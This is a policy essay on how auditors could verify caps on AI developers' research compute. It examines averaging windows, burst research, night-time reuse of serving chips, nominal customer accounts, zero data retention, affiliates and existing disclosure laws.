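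Window dressing explains only part of the quarter-end movement. Research by the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, attributes about half of the year-end contractions to it, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*. Three financial trade associations, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that there was no substantive evidence of the practice, and called daily or monthly averages a significant operational challenge. Bostrom, Bowman and colleagues (2025) did find quarter-end pullbacks in *What Happens on Quarter-Ends in the Repo Market*, but note that this behaviour seems older than the leverage ratio and also occurs at many month-ends. They suspect several rules contribute.

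Window dressing affected banks' reported figures enough to matter. The ECB's *Closing the blinds on banks’ window dressing* (2024) reports that quarter-end leverage ratios differed from quarterly averages by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points at several banks, and by 0.9 points at one, when the minimum is 3 percent. The scores used to set extra capital requirements for the largest banks were up to 15 percent lower at year-end than at other times. American Banker's *Banks may be using Lehman-style trick to disguise their debt* cites a warning from the Bank for International Settlements that the leverage ratio "may end up being met only four times a year".

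In January 2017, Britain's largest banks had to switch from monthly to daily averages when they reported the ratio. Kotidis and van Horen (2018), in *Repo Market Functioning*, compared how much repo four affected dealers and 12 unaffected dealers accepted from the same clients. After the change, the affected dealers accepted 27 percent less, while the others accepted 14 percent more. Daily averaging therefore made the limit bind, but some of the business moved to companies the limit didn't cover. A cap on research computing could have the same side effect.

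Regulators have continued in this direction. Large EU banks now have to report quarterly averages and daily amounts for repo and similar trades, and in 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed replacing several once-a-year measurements with averages. Averages should suit a research budget even better than they suit a bank, because research accumulates and the budget is mostly meant to limit the total. A bank can fail on any day, so a good quarterly average is little reassurance if the bank was badly overextended mid-quarter.

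### How large a burst an average permits

An average still leaves the developer free to choose when to do its research. If research may use a share *c* of all computing over a period of *T* days, and takes a share *m* while it runs, the allowance lasts for

*t* = *cT* ÷ *m* days.

Under a 15 percent cap, this gives:

| Research's share during the burst | Two weeks | Quarter (90 days) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
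| 100% | 2.1 days | 13.5 days | 55 days |
| 40% | 5.3 days | 34 days | 137 days |
| 20% | 10.5 days | 67.5 days | 274 days |

Every burst in a column uses the same number of accelerator-hours. Few developers could turn away all their customers for two weeks, so a burst at 40 percent is more realistic than one at 100 percent. The formula assumes that research stops between bursts. If research continued at 5 percent, a burst at 40 percent could last four days in a two-week period, or about 26 days in a quarter.

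Even a short burst can involve a lot of computing. In 2.1 days, all of OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents would supply as many accelerator-hours as the 16,000 H100s that trained the largest Llama 3 model would in about 228 days. No single training run could use the whole fleet that quickly, but thousands of separate experiments and research agents might.

If the cap applies to calendar quarters, a developer can do its research at the end of one quarter and the start of the next. At full use, it can then do research for 27 days in a row instead of 13.5. A rolling average prevents this because it applies to every stretch of 90 days, so a second full burst can't begin until the first starts to drop out of the window. A rolling average doesn't shorten a single burst, and it needs a rule for the first 90 days, when the window still includes research from before the cap.

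A peak limit restricts *m* directly. If research could never exceed 20 percent on any day and also had to average 15 percent, a burst could run at most a third above the average, as in the last row of the table. Setting the peak at 15 percent would rule out bursts, but it would also forbid ordinary unevenness, such as a busy week when a large training run overlaps with the tests of an earlier model. A daily peak limit is also itself an average over 24 hours, so a 20 percent limit would still let the whole fleet do research for 4.8 hours.

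Snapshots on random days are much better than snapshots on known dates, because the developer can't plan around them. Over many inspections they give the right average, but a few can be badly off. If a developer does all its research in 13.5 days of a quarter, using every accelerator, a single random inspection has a 15 percent chance of finding research on all of them and an 85 percent chance of finding none. The auditor would need to inspect on about 14 random days to have a 90 percent chance of seeing any research. If the same amount of research ran on 40 percent of the accelerators, it would take longer, and five random days would be enough. Continuous logs avoid the problem if they are complete.

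Larsen and Dean suggest a public disclosure every two weeks, and their proposed database records a time window for each workload. The published percentages would hide a burst of research computing within those two weeks, but the auditor could still see it. Work done before the rule starts is harder to catch. The AI Futures Project warns that companies facing a pause might generate training data in advance and use it later. Reports that begin with the pause would not include the accelerator-hours used to generate that data, so the auditor would need to know when the developer created each large dataset.

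### Do bursts matter if the total is honest?

A burst adds no accelerator-hours and may waste some. A formula Tadepalli uses to combine labour and research compute gives a rough estimate of the loss. If the number of researchers stays the same and they make progress only while they have compute, using the 15 percent allowance in a burst at 40 percent would yield about 58 percent as much progress as using it steadily, and a burst at full use would yield about 35 percent. The real loss should be smaller, because researchers can study results and plan experiments between bursts.

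Research agents could remove most of this loss. A developer can't hire 10,000 people for five days, but it can run 10,000 extra agents for that long. If labour rises and falls with compute, the formula gives the same progress for a burst as for steady use. Bursts therefore become more attractive as agents do more of the research.

A burst can finish a project sooner. A project that needs the entire allowance finishes at the end of the period if research runs steadily, but after *cT* ÷ *m* days in a burst. If *m* is 40 percent, that is almost nine days sooner with a two-week period, 56 days sooner with a quarterly one and 228 days sooner with an annual one. These are upper limits, since a training run rarely goes 2.7 times as fast on 2.7 times as many accelerators, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

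Once the developer has used up its allowance to get this head start, it can't use a newly finished model to speed up its research until the next period begins, although it can sell the model to customers. Over several periods, it completes no more research than a developer that works steadily.

Whether the head start matters depends on the purpose of the cap. A nine-day head start hardly changes the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect from a 15 percent cap, but with an annual average, a developer could bring a decisive training run forward by more than half that delay. If the cap is meant to give governments time to react to dangerous capabilities, a burst at full use is worse, because research then runs at almost seven times the average pace the cap allows. A developer that uses its year's allowance by the end of February also loses no research time if the rule is repealed in March.

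### Research at night

A developer keeps enough accelerators for its customers' busiest hours, so some are free for research at other times. Demand follows a daily cycle. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to an inference platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Traffic was highest on weekday afternoons and evenings, by Universal Time, and lower overnight and at weekends. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) describes other traffic, in which requests were lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. and highest between 3 and 4 p.m.

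In DeepSeek's public account, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces, all the servers handle customers' requests during the day, and DeepSeek moves some of them to research and training at night. Over 24 hours in late February 2025, its two main models occupied 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average, with eight GPUs in each server. Customer service therefore left free 18.4 percent of the accelerator-hours on those 278 servers, or 9,840 over the day.

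These figures give a peak-to-average ratio of 1.23. The peak-to-trough ratio depends on how use changes over the day. If use rose and fell in a smooth wave, the peak would be about 1.6 times the trough. If it stayed at the peak for 16 hours and then dropped to a constant level for eight, the ratio would be about 2.2. One day at one company is weak evidence. A developer with customers spread evenly around the world should have a flatter cycle.

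Even so, the free hours could be enough to break a cap. Suppose that a developer assigned 51 percent of its accelerators to customers and 20 percent to research, as in Larsen and Dean's capped example, and had DeepSeek's daily cycle. Using all the free hours for research would add 9.4 percentage points to the research share, an increase of almost half. If the developer instead assigned 70 percent to customers and 5 percent to capabilities research, the free hours would add 12.9 points and more than triple that research. In both cases, a report of assigned accelerators would be the same whether or not the extra research took place.

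Besides falling at night, customer demand can drop for months or for only seconds. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, daily requests peaked in late summer and autumn 2025 and then fell into early 2026, so a fleet built for the peak would have had spare capacity for months. *DualScale* (2026) shows sharp swings from second to second in traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Only research that shares a running model with customers could use gaps that short.

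Developers may also borrow chips from customer service without waiting for a quiet period. *ROSE* (2026) proposes using customer-serving GPUs for reinforcement learning whenever the training needs more attempts than its own GPUs can generate. Providers can also free up chips during busy hours. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) notes that providers may handle high demand by sending requests to compressed models, which need less computing.

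Nixon and colleagues found that requests and tokens followed different trends over the year, as inputs became longer and outputs shorter. An auditor therefore can't use the number of customer requests to work out how many accelerators customers used. The auditor needs the developer's logs of what each accelerator was running, hour by hour.

### Idle and reserved accelerators

Accelerators held for customers are easy to misclassify. If they run research for six hours, those hours are research, even though the developer can reasonably say that it holds them for customers. The hours when they run nothing belong in a separate standby category. But when accelerators sit idle inside a research job, as in the TIDE case study, nobody else can use them, so their idle time should count as research.

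The effect of a minimum share for customers, such as the 70 percent in the AI Futures Project's example, also depends on whether standby hours count as serving customers. If they do, a developer can meet the minimum with 70 percent of its accelerators, and customers will use about 57 percent of its computing if demand follows DeepSeek's cycle. If only hours in use count, the developer has to make about 86 percent of its accelerators available to customers at the peak. The remaining 14 percent is too small for the other 30 percent of the work, which is mostly safety research, so the developer would have to do some of that research on customers' accelerators at night. A strict rule could therefore make time-slicing necessary, so an auditor shouldn't treat time-slicing as a sign of cheating.

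The group's simplest option avoids this by pausing capabilities work altogether. Companies could use their compute only to serve customers and would have to leave the rest idle. This rule is easier to define, but it wastes the accelerators that customers don't need at night, and somebody still has to confirm that they are idle.

Larsen and Dean's idle category includes new racks that haven't started work. If research is capped at a percentage of total accelerators, counting these racks in the total raises the cap. For example, if a developer with 100 accelerators takes delivery of 41 more and leaves them switched off, a 15 percent cap allows research to use 21 accelerators instead of 15. Leaving new accelerators out of the total until they enter service would prevent this.

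The idle share also needs separate evidence. If the developer calculates it by subtracting all logged work from the total, any job missing from the logs will look like idle time. In the capped example, research has 20 percent and 7 percent is idle. If that 7 percent were unlogged research, research's true share would be 27 percent, more than a third higher. A power meter could help detect unlogged work, since busy accelerators draw far more electricity than idle ones.

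## How can research be recorded as customer use or moved to another company?

An auditor with complete hourly logs knows which account used each accelerator, but not who will use the results or what research ran on another company's accelerators. Larsen and Dean call these gaps "misclassifying capabilities compute" and "external compute", and count both among the weaknesses of VCAD that worry them most.

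Both gaps can open without anyone lying. For example, a manager whose research allowance has shrunk might buy a dataset from a contractor instead of generating it in-house, because the contractor has spare accelerators. The developer's reported research then falls, but about as many accelerators are doing the same work as before.

Larsen and Dean recommend that each report state explicitly that the company does no such work. They would first include the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, and later include it in financial disclosures or require it under a regulation with real penalties. A chief executive who is liable for such a statement has a strong reason to check it. But the statement means little until someone defines who counts as a customer and which entities count as part of the company.

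According to the proposal's supplements, the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would equal almost a third of research's 20 percent share in the proposal's capped example.

### Who holds, pays for and benefits from an account

The account holder is whoever signed up, but other people may pay for the account or use the results.

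| Account | Holder | Who pays | Who uses the results | Reasonable category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents at a bank | Bank | Bank | Bank | Serving customers |
| University group with free credits | University | Developer | Anyone who reads its papers | Disputed |
| Contractor making training data for the developer | Contractor | Contractor, which recovers the cost in its fee | Developer | Capabilities research |
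| Capabilities researcher at the developer, signed in with an ordinary subscription | Researcher | Researcher or developer | Developer | Capabilities research |
| Start-up improving its own AI model | Start-up | Start-up | Start-up | Disputed |

A nominal customer account is listed in the developer's records as a customer's, but its work serves the developer's own research. The contractor and the researcher in the table both have one, perhaps without meaning to hide anything. A published total combines their accelerator-hours with the bank's.

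The log that Larsen and Dean propose records less about customer use than about research. A research job's entry names its owner, code and datasets, the agent that started it and any further jobs it started. An entry for internal inference identifies the research jobs it launched. A customer's entry gives the model, time window, number of tokens, whether the traffic is used in training, and usually the text. It identifies the user by an API key (a code that links a program's requests to an account) or by a sign-in. No field records who pays or who receives the results.

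Even a very large nominal account could be hard to notice. A thousand researchers who each used $600 of inference a day, the median at OpenAI in mid-August, would use $600,000 a day. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so at a company of that size the account would make up less than 1 percent of revenue, as many large business customers do.

Larsen and Dean also want each report to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen in proportion to the compute they use. This should help catch capabilities research that a developer has labelled as safety work. Customer accounts aren't research projects, so they presumably fall outside the sample.

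Sometimes an account holder doesn't know who is using the account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, which are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. So an auditor who confirms that an account belongs to a real bank may still not know whether the bank is using it.

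### Accounts whose text the developer doesn't keep

Under zero data retention, a contract term common among banks, hospitals and law firms, the developer doesn't keep a customer's prompts and outputs. It still knows how many tokens the account used, when, and on which model. Larsen and Dean's log omits only the transcript for these accounts, but the transcript is what would distinguish a program for processing loans from one for training models.

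Anthropic has changed its terms for such customers several times this year, for reasons unrelated to research budgets. On June 9 it began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days on its strongest models, the Mythos class, even for customers with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. In September it announced a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* describes automated monitoring on the customers' own clouds. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by late November business customers could keep prompts and responses on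 their own servers.

The June policy would have given an auditor a little time. If a report covered two weeks, text from the first day would have remained for 16 days after the period ended. If it covered a quarter, text from the first two months would already have been gone. Anthropic also let only a small group of reviewers read the text, and only if a conversation was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A check on research budgets meets neither condition. For customers who reached the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the text stayed in those cloud environments. Now that customers can hold the text themselves, an auditor might have to ask each of them for it.

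How the auditor counts these accounts matters a great deal under a tight cap. Suppose that 30 percent of customer serving in Larsen and Dean's capped example, or 15.3 percent of all compute, has zero data retention. If the auditor counts all of it as customer serving, recorded research stays at 20 percent, and nobody knows how much of the 15.3 percent is actually research. If the auditor counts all of it as research, recorded research rises to 35.3 percent, and the developer exceeds its cap even if all of that compute served real customers, such as hospitals that want privacy.

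An estimate based on accounts whose text the auditor can read would fall between these extremes. If 5 percent of the compute on those accounts were the developer's own research, applying that rate to the unreadable accounts would add less than one percentage point. But the two groups may differ, because customers choose zero data retention for sensitive work, and an account used to hide research from an auditor would also be more likely to have it.

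A simpler rule could fix part of the problem by reserving zero data retention for customers who are independent of the developer, and requiring the developer, its affiliates and its contractors to keep their transcripts. Larsen and Dean's log also allows zero data retention for internal inference, but it's hard to see why a developer would need to keep its own research agents' text from its auditor. Under this rule, the bank would keep its privacy, and the auditor would only have to establish who is independent, which doesn't require reading anyone's prompts.

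### Customer traffic that becomes training data

A real customer's account can still contribute to research, because the developer may train on the conversations. Larsen and Dean count this traffic as capabilities research. The AI Futures Project's August proposal would instead ban developers from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data from outside.

The two example splits in Larsen and Dean's proposal assume that a developer under the cap trains on a much smaller share of its customer traffic. Without a cap, customers use 19 percent of compute and the traffic that feeds into training uses another 2 percent, so the developer trains on about a tenth of all customer traffic. With the cap, customer serving grows to 51 percent and the traffic that feeds into training shrinks to 1 percent, so the developer trains on about a fiftieth. If it still trained on a tenth, that traffic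 would use about 5 percent of compute, and capabilities research would come to 24 percent instead of 20. A developer that moves compute to its customers must therefore become much more selective about what it trains on, or serving more customers will push it over the cap.

When a developer generates training data itself, it may produce a hundred answers and keep the best one, and all hundred count as research. If it instead picks the best of a hundred customers' conversations, only that one counts, because only that one has fed into training. The resulting data may be about equally good, but selecting it this way uses a hundredth as much of the research computing budget. Counting all hundred conversations would overstate the computing used for research, since the customers would have had them anyway, but counting only one understates how much the research gained from having a hundred to choose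 from.

A developer might serve a customer in January, report the accelerator-hours as customer serving, and decide in June to train on the conversation. In August 2025 Anthropic began keeping consumers' chats for up to five years if they agreed to training, so the delay could last years. The rule could count the hours as research in January, which would mean correcting a figure that an auditor had already approved, or count them toward June's limit, although the accelerators were doing something else that month. Counting them in June seems better to me, since the developer makes its choice then and can still stay within its limit.

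A ban on training on customer data avoids this arithmetic, but someone still has to define what it covers. Developers can learn from customers without training on their words. For example, an engineer who notices thousands of users complaining about the same kind of mistake may write new practice tasks to fix it. A strict ban could also stop developers from using real attempts at misuse to train the classifiers that detect misuse.

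### Where one company's computing ends

A research budget must specify which compute it covers, as well as what counts as research. The rule could count the accelerators the developer owns, the compute it pays for, or all compute used by its corporate group. The table applies each version to research that helps the developer.

| Who does the research, and where | Developer's own chips | Developer's spending | Group's total use |
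|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate, on the affiliate's chips | Missed | Missed, unless the developer pays | Included |
| Start-up funded jointly by several developers | Missed | Fees included, investment usually missed | Included only if one developer controls it |
| University or other research partner | Missed | Only the part the developer pays for | Missed |
| Cloud supplier's engineers, at the supplier's expense | Missed | Missed | Missed, unless the supplier belongs to the group |
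| Developer, on capacity rented at home or abroad | Missed | Included | Included |
| Foreign affiliate, on capacity it rents itself | Missed | Missed, unless the developer pays | Included if the rule applies worldwide |
| Developer's researchers, using a rival's model | Missed | Included | Missed, unless the rule counts bought inference |

Counting only the chips a developer owns would miss a lot of compute, because much of the industry rents its chips. Forlini reports that Anthropic gets its compute mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that it also has agreements with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

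Spending is a better guide, but payment and use can happen at different times. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes worth $42 billion that cover Anthropic's chip rent, with interest that compounds instead of being paid in cash. A rule that counted cash when it left the company would record research on those chips long after it took place. Normal accounting would record the rent when Anthropic used the chips, so the rule should follow the accounts. Even then, it would miss research that a partner does in exchange for free use of a model, because no money is spent.

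Even a group-wide rule can fail to cover a jointly funded start-up. Suppose three developers each own a third of a company that generates training data, and each has a right to use everything it makes. None of them controls the company, so it belongs to no group, although all of its compute serves their research. The rule could divide the start-up's accelerator-hours among the owners in proportion to their shares, which gives the right total for the industry. It could instead count all of the hours toward each owner, since each receives all of the data. That better reflects how much research each developer benefits from, but it counts the same hour three times.

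A definition can easily include computing capacity rented abroad. If the developer signs the contract, the work counts as the developer's wherever the chips are. If a foreign affiliate signs it, a rule covering the whole corporate group worldwide includes it too. Finding the contract is harder, especially when there are intermediaries. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes a brokered resale market for servers. The owner of the chips may then know the broker but not the company using them, and the company that originally rented the chips may report them as its own.

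Researchers can also use a competitor's model, which Lifland lists among the things an auditor has to check. The chips belong to the competitor or its suppliers, and the competitor correctly reports the work as serving customers, so neither company's figures count it as research. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its models after OpenAI's technical staff used Anthropic's coding tools. Anthropic called this a breach of its terms, while OpenAI said that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry. Counting the inference a developer buys as well as the inference it runs would close this gap, and invoices would show roughly how much it bought.

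### Suppliers that are also investors and customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. In June, Fortune (2026) listed all three among Anthropic's backers, along with the chip designer Nvidia. According to Forlini, Anthropic's prospectus calls these relationships "multifaceted and complex" and warns that the suppliers might put their own need for compute first or learn things about Anthropic's business that help them compete. These relationships are legal, public and commercially sensible, but they make an auditor's work difficult even if everyone is honest.

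Amazon's cloud business, for example, resells Anthropic's model, Claude, to companies such as banks, which is plainly serving customers. Amazon's programmers may also use Claude to improve the software behind its shops, and that is serving customers too. Amazon also designs Trainium, the chip that runs much of Anthropic's work. Anthropic said in 2024 that its engineers were writing low-level software for Trainium and working with Amazon's chip designers on future versions.

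Suppose an Amazon engineer with an ordinary paid account uses Claude to make Trainium's software 10 percent faster. Every company that rents Trainium benefits, and Anthropic benefits more than most because it rents so much. Its researchers gain the equivalent of 10 percent more of those chips. The record of the session would look much the same if the engineer had been speeding up a payroll program. If an Anthropic engineer had done the same work with the same model, it would have counted as Anthropic's capabilities research.

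If all of Amazon's use of Claude counted as Anthropic's research, the shops' software would use up Anthropic's computing budget, but if none of it counted, the budget would leave out work that Anthropic's own engineers may have helped to plan. Counting only part of it requires somebody to check who planned each project, who has rights to the results, and whether Anthropic gets them earlier or on better terms than other customers do.

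The usual definition of an affiliate, which depends on control, doesn't help much either. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a company of their own, and an independent trust generally has the power to elect most of the board, so none of the three suppliers has control. Anthropic also has a class of shares without votes, held mainly by what the prospectus calls strategic business partners. Amazon's stake is capped at 12 percent, Rijo reports, and Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A supplier can therefore have a large financial interest in Anthropic's success with few or no votes.

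Treating companies as affiliates whenever they share an owner causes the opposite problem. Google owns all of DeepMind and part of Anthropic, so without a minimum shareholding, DeepMind and Anthropic would be affiliates and have to share one research budget, even though they are rivals. So would Anthropic and OpenAI, because Microsoft owns part of both. A threshold of 25 percent would avoid these results, but a company that owned 12 percent of a developer and did joint research with it would not count as an affiliate.

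Public accounts offer limited help in working out how much compute is involved. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, written before the prospectus, notes that Anthropic's two largest arrangements, a deal for up to a million of Google's chips and a Trainium deal reported at nearly $100 billion, appeared in the suppliers' filings only as part of bigger totals. The smaller SpaceX agreement had a named entry in SpaceX's own prospectus. An outsider comparing what Anthropic says it bought with what its suppliers say they sold would have the most trouble with the largest deals.

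### An independent customer that does AI research

Suppose a university group uses a developer's model to find a better way of training models and publishes it, or a start-up does the same work and sells the method to anyone who wants it. Both are customers with no other connection to the developer. Their work is still capabilities research done on the developer's accelerators, and the developer can use the results.

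If the cap is meant to slow AI progress, there is a case for counting this work, because a better training method speeds up progress no matter whose employees found it. Research agents make the issue more urgent because the model may now do much of the work that the customer's staff used to do. An exemption would also give companies a reason to move research into the exempt category. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies adjust or reframe their activities to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress.

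Independent AI research by customers could use a substantial amount of compute. If it made up 5 percent of customer serving, it would use 2.6 percent of all compute in Larsen and Dean's capped example, about an eighth as much as the developer's own capabilities research. In the August proposal, where customers get 70 percent of compute and capabilities research gets 5 percent, it would use 3.5 percent of all compute, or 70 percent as much as the developer's own capabilities research. Nobody has published a measurement of how much customer serving is actually independent AI research.

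On the other hand, the developer doesn't choose this research and often can't know about it. To count it, the developer or an auditor would have to read what customers write, including customers with zero data retention. Counting it would also give the developer a reason to turn AI researchers away, because each one would use up some of its budget. University groups, some of which study the models' dangers, would probably lose access first. Westover and Sheffield also mention that outside access has the benefit of spreading power and information about what the models can do.

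Publication also changes the competitive effect. A university's paper, like the published safety research in the August proposal, is open to every developer. It may speed up the whole industry, but it doesn't help any one developer get around its limit.

I think the arguments against counting are stronger for customers who are really independent, provided the rule has a good test of independence. US tax law has one that could be adapted. A company can claim a tax credit for research it pays somebody else to do if it made the agreement before the work began, has a right to the results, and must pay even if the research fails. By that test, a contractor making training data to order is doing the developer's research, but a university group with its own grant is not. Work done with free credits is harder to classify. It seems independent if the developer gives the credits to any qualified academic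 and asks for nothing in return, but looks more like a commission if the developer asks for early access to the results.

The test would miss research that a start-up does at its own risk, in the reasonable hope that a developer will buy the results or the whole company. The start-up has no agreement in advance, so its work counts as independent. If a developer buys exclusive rights to the research, the rule could count the compute behind it toward the developer's limit on the date of purchase. This would work only if the start-up had kept records of that compute, which it had no duty to do at the time.

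Even with a perfect test of independence, a cap on individual developers can't stop the industry from progressing through published research. The August proposal partly addresses this by measuring how capable the models are and adjusting the required shares if progress is faster than expected. Developers would then face tighter limits because of discoveries they didn't make, but nobody would have to read a university's prompts.

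### What rules from other fields would catch

**Group-wide accounts.** Accounting rules already require a parent company to combine its figures with those of the companies it controls. A similar rule for compute would count research that a developer moved to a subsidiary. Such a rule can fail, as it did with Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. At the time, a company could leave certain partnerships out of its accounts if independent investors controlled them and had put in at least 3 percent of the partnerships' assets. Enron used such partnerships to hide debts and losses, and had to restate several years of profits, partly because one partnership had fallen short of the 3 percent. US standard-setters then began to consider who bore most of a partnership's losses and received most of its gains. The rules for a research budget could likewise consider who receives the results,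 instead of relying on votes alone.

Applying a cap to a wider corporate group can also loosen it if the cap is a percentage of total compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind, including the serving of its models, used about 46 percent of Google's compute. If a 15 percent cap applied to Google as a whole and the rest of Google did no capabilities research, DeepMind could use about a third of its own compute for that research. The rule should therefore count research across the whole group but calculate the percentage from the AI developer's compute alone.

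**Related-party disclosure.** Companies must also report dealings with parties close enough to influence them. Under the international standard, a shareholder with at least 20 percent of the votes normally counts as having significant influence. A supplier or customer doesn't count as a related party merely because the company depends on it. A business partner with few votes could therefore fall outside the rule, unless it had influence in some other way, such as a seat on the board.

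Disclosure can also be useless to its readers. Enron's annual report mentioned deals with partnerships run by one of its own senior officers and said the terms were reasonable compared with what outsiders would have offered. A committee of Enron's board later found that the notes in the report hadn't made clear what was going on. Similarly, a note that gave only a contract's value wouldn't help an auditor check a research budget. The auditor needs to know the accelerator-hours, the purpose of the work and who has the rights to its results.

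**Arm's-length pricing.** Tax authorities require related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay. The economists Andrew Bernard, Bradford Jensen and Peter Schott found that US exporters charged related companies substantially less than unrelated ones for the same products. The gap was smaller for commodities, which have well-known market prices. Inference has published prices too, so an auditor could easily spot an account that paid a tenth of the usual rate.

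But a low price is weak evidence of a nominal account, because large customers and universities get discounts for ordinary reasons. A normal price is even weaker evidence that a customer is independent, because a contractor could pay the full published price for every token and pass the cost on to the developer in its fee. Arm's-length rules exist to put profits in the right country, and for that purpose it doesn't matter who uses the output.

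**Beneficial-ownership rules** require a company to name the people who ultimately own or control it, often with a 25 percent threshold. They would help an auditor discover that a supposedly independent customer belonged to the developer or its founders. Compliance has been poor. In *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to company-formation firms in over 180 countries. International standards required these firms to identify their clients, but in almost half of the replies the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they didn't ask for any identity documents. Firms in well-known tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States.

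The United States, which has the most AI developers, has also weakened its law. In March 2025, the Treasury dropped its ownership-reporting requirement for companies formed in the country. An auditor of American developers would therefore need a right to demand ownership information directly. Even accurate ownership records wouldn't expose a contractor with unrelated owners, which may be the most common kind of nominal account.

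In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules that would require cloud companies to check who their foreign customers are, as banks must do with their customers, and to report when foreign customers train certain large models. Such rules could help find capacity rented by a foreign affiliate, but not by an American developer's American affiliate, because they were meant to keep foreign adversaries from misusing US computing power.

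Cloud companies have an advantage over banks because they can observe how a customer uses their machines as well as who the customer is. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect customers who split or modify their work to avoid a regulation. This is encouraging for large training runs, which have a recognizable pattern of computing, but research agents are harder to detect because their inference looks like any other customer's. A provider also sees only what runs on its own machines. Anthropic alone uses at least four providers, which compete with one another, so an auditor would have to collect and combine the records from each.

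## How detailed must reports be to close each gap?

A research compute budget needs a published report and the records behind it. The report can be as short as Larsen and Dean's example, a single bar divided into five shares. The records may have millions of entries, but only the auditor has to see them. A developer can therefore prove how much research it does without telling its rivals what the research is about. Lifland considers the verified records essential and publication desirable but less necessary.

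The AI Futures Project lists several levels of access for auditors, from reading public information to working permanently inside the company. METR has tried two of the levels in between. It got answers to high-level questions for its Frontier Risk Report, and it had roughly an employee's access at Anthropic. An auditor can get totals by asking high-level questions, but it probably needs at least an employee's access to look up individual jobs.

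### Time, company, account and task

A report can be detailed in four ways, including by time and by company. Detail about time depends on how long an interval each figure covers and whether the figure is a snapshot or a total. Detail about companies depends on which legal entities the report includes. Casper and colleagues let one "developer" consist of several legal entities in a formal partnership, so that partners can't stay below a threshold by splitting a project between them.

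Account details show who used the computing, but the developer may not have all of them. Anthropic, for example, earns 48 percent of its revenue through cloud partners, according to Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks*. If the developer's records list only the cloud company, the auditor needs that company's records to identify the customer who made a request, such as a bank or contractor.

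Detail about tasks can range from broad categories such as "research" down to single jobs. More detail of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. A developer could publish its research share every minute and still leave out a subsidiary that does a fifth of the research.

### What developers already have to report

The main laws in force ask for other things than a research budget would need:

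| Law | Time | Company | Account | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Every quarter at most | Listed company and the companies it controls | Customers that bring in at least 10% of revenue | Research and development spending |
| California's SB 53 | Risk summaries, usually every three months | Large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | None | Catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
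| EU AI Act | Within two weeks of a model meeting the 10²⁵ threshold | The model's provider | None | Computing used to train that model |

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, so it now has a listed company's duties. US accounting rules require it to state its total research and development expense, but this total combines researchers' pay with their computing. The company must also disclose when a single customer provides at least 10 percent of its revenue, which would have been about $1.6 billion in the first half of 2026, but it doesn't have to name the customer. Google DeepMind's costs aren't listed separately in its parent company's accounts. The great advantage of securities law for a research budget is that investors and regulators can sue over false statements.

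SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, to publish a safety framework and to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It doesn't require them to report how many accelerator-hours went to research. It does forbid materially false statements about complying with the framework, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned in about 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. A compute disclosure in the framework would therefore have little legal force.

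The law's threshold is also a poor measure of how much research a company does. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including the later stages of training. According to a reply to the post, "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more, so Anthropic may well be above the threshold as a company. But a model at or below the threshold isn't a "frontier model" under SB 53, however many experiments went into it.

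The EU AI Act also counts computing per model. A provider must record the computing used to train a model in its technical documentation, and give that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, suggests counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the weights of a deployed model. This would presumably leave out computing used for an abandoned experiment, or by a coding agent that improved the training program. The study recommends using such thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and a count per model is good enough for that purpose.

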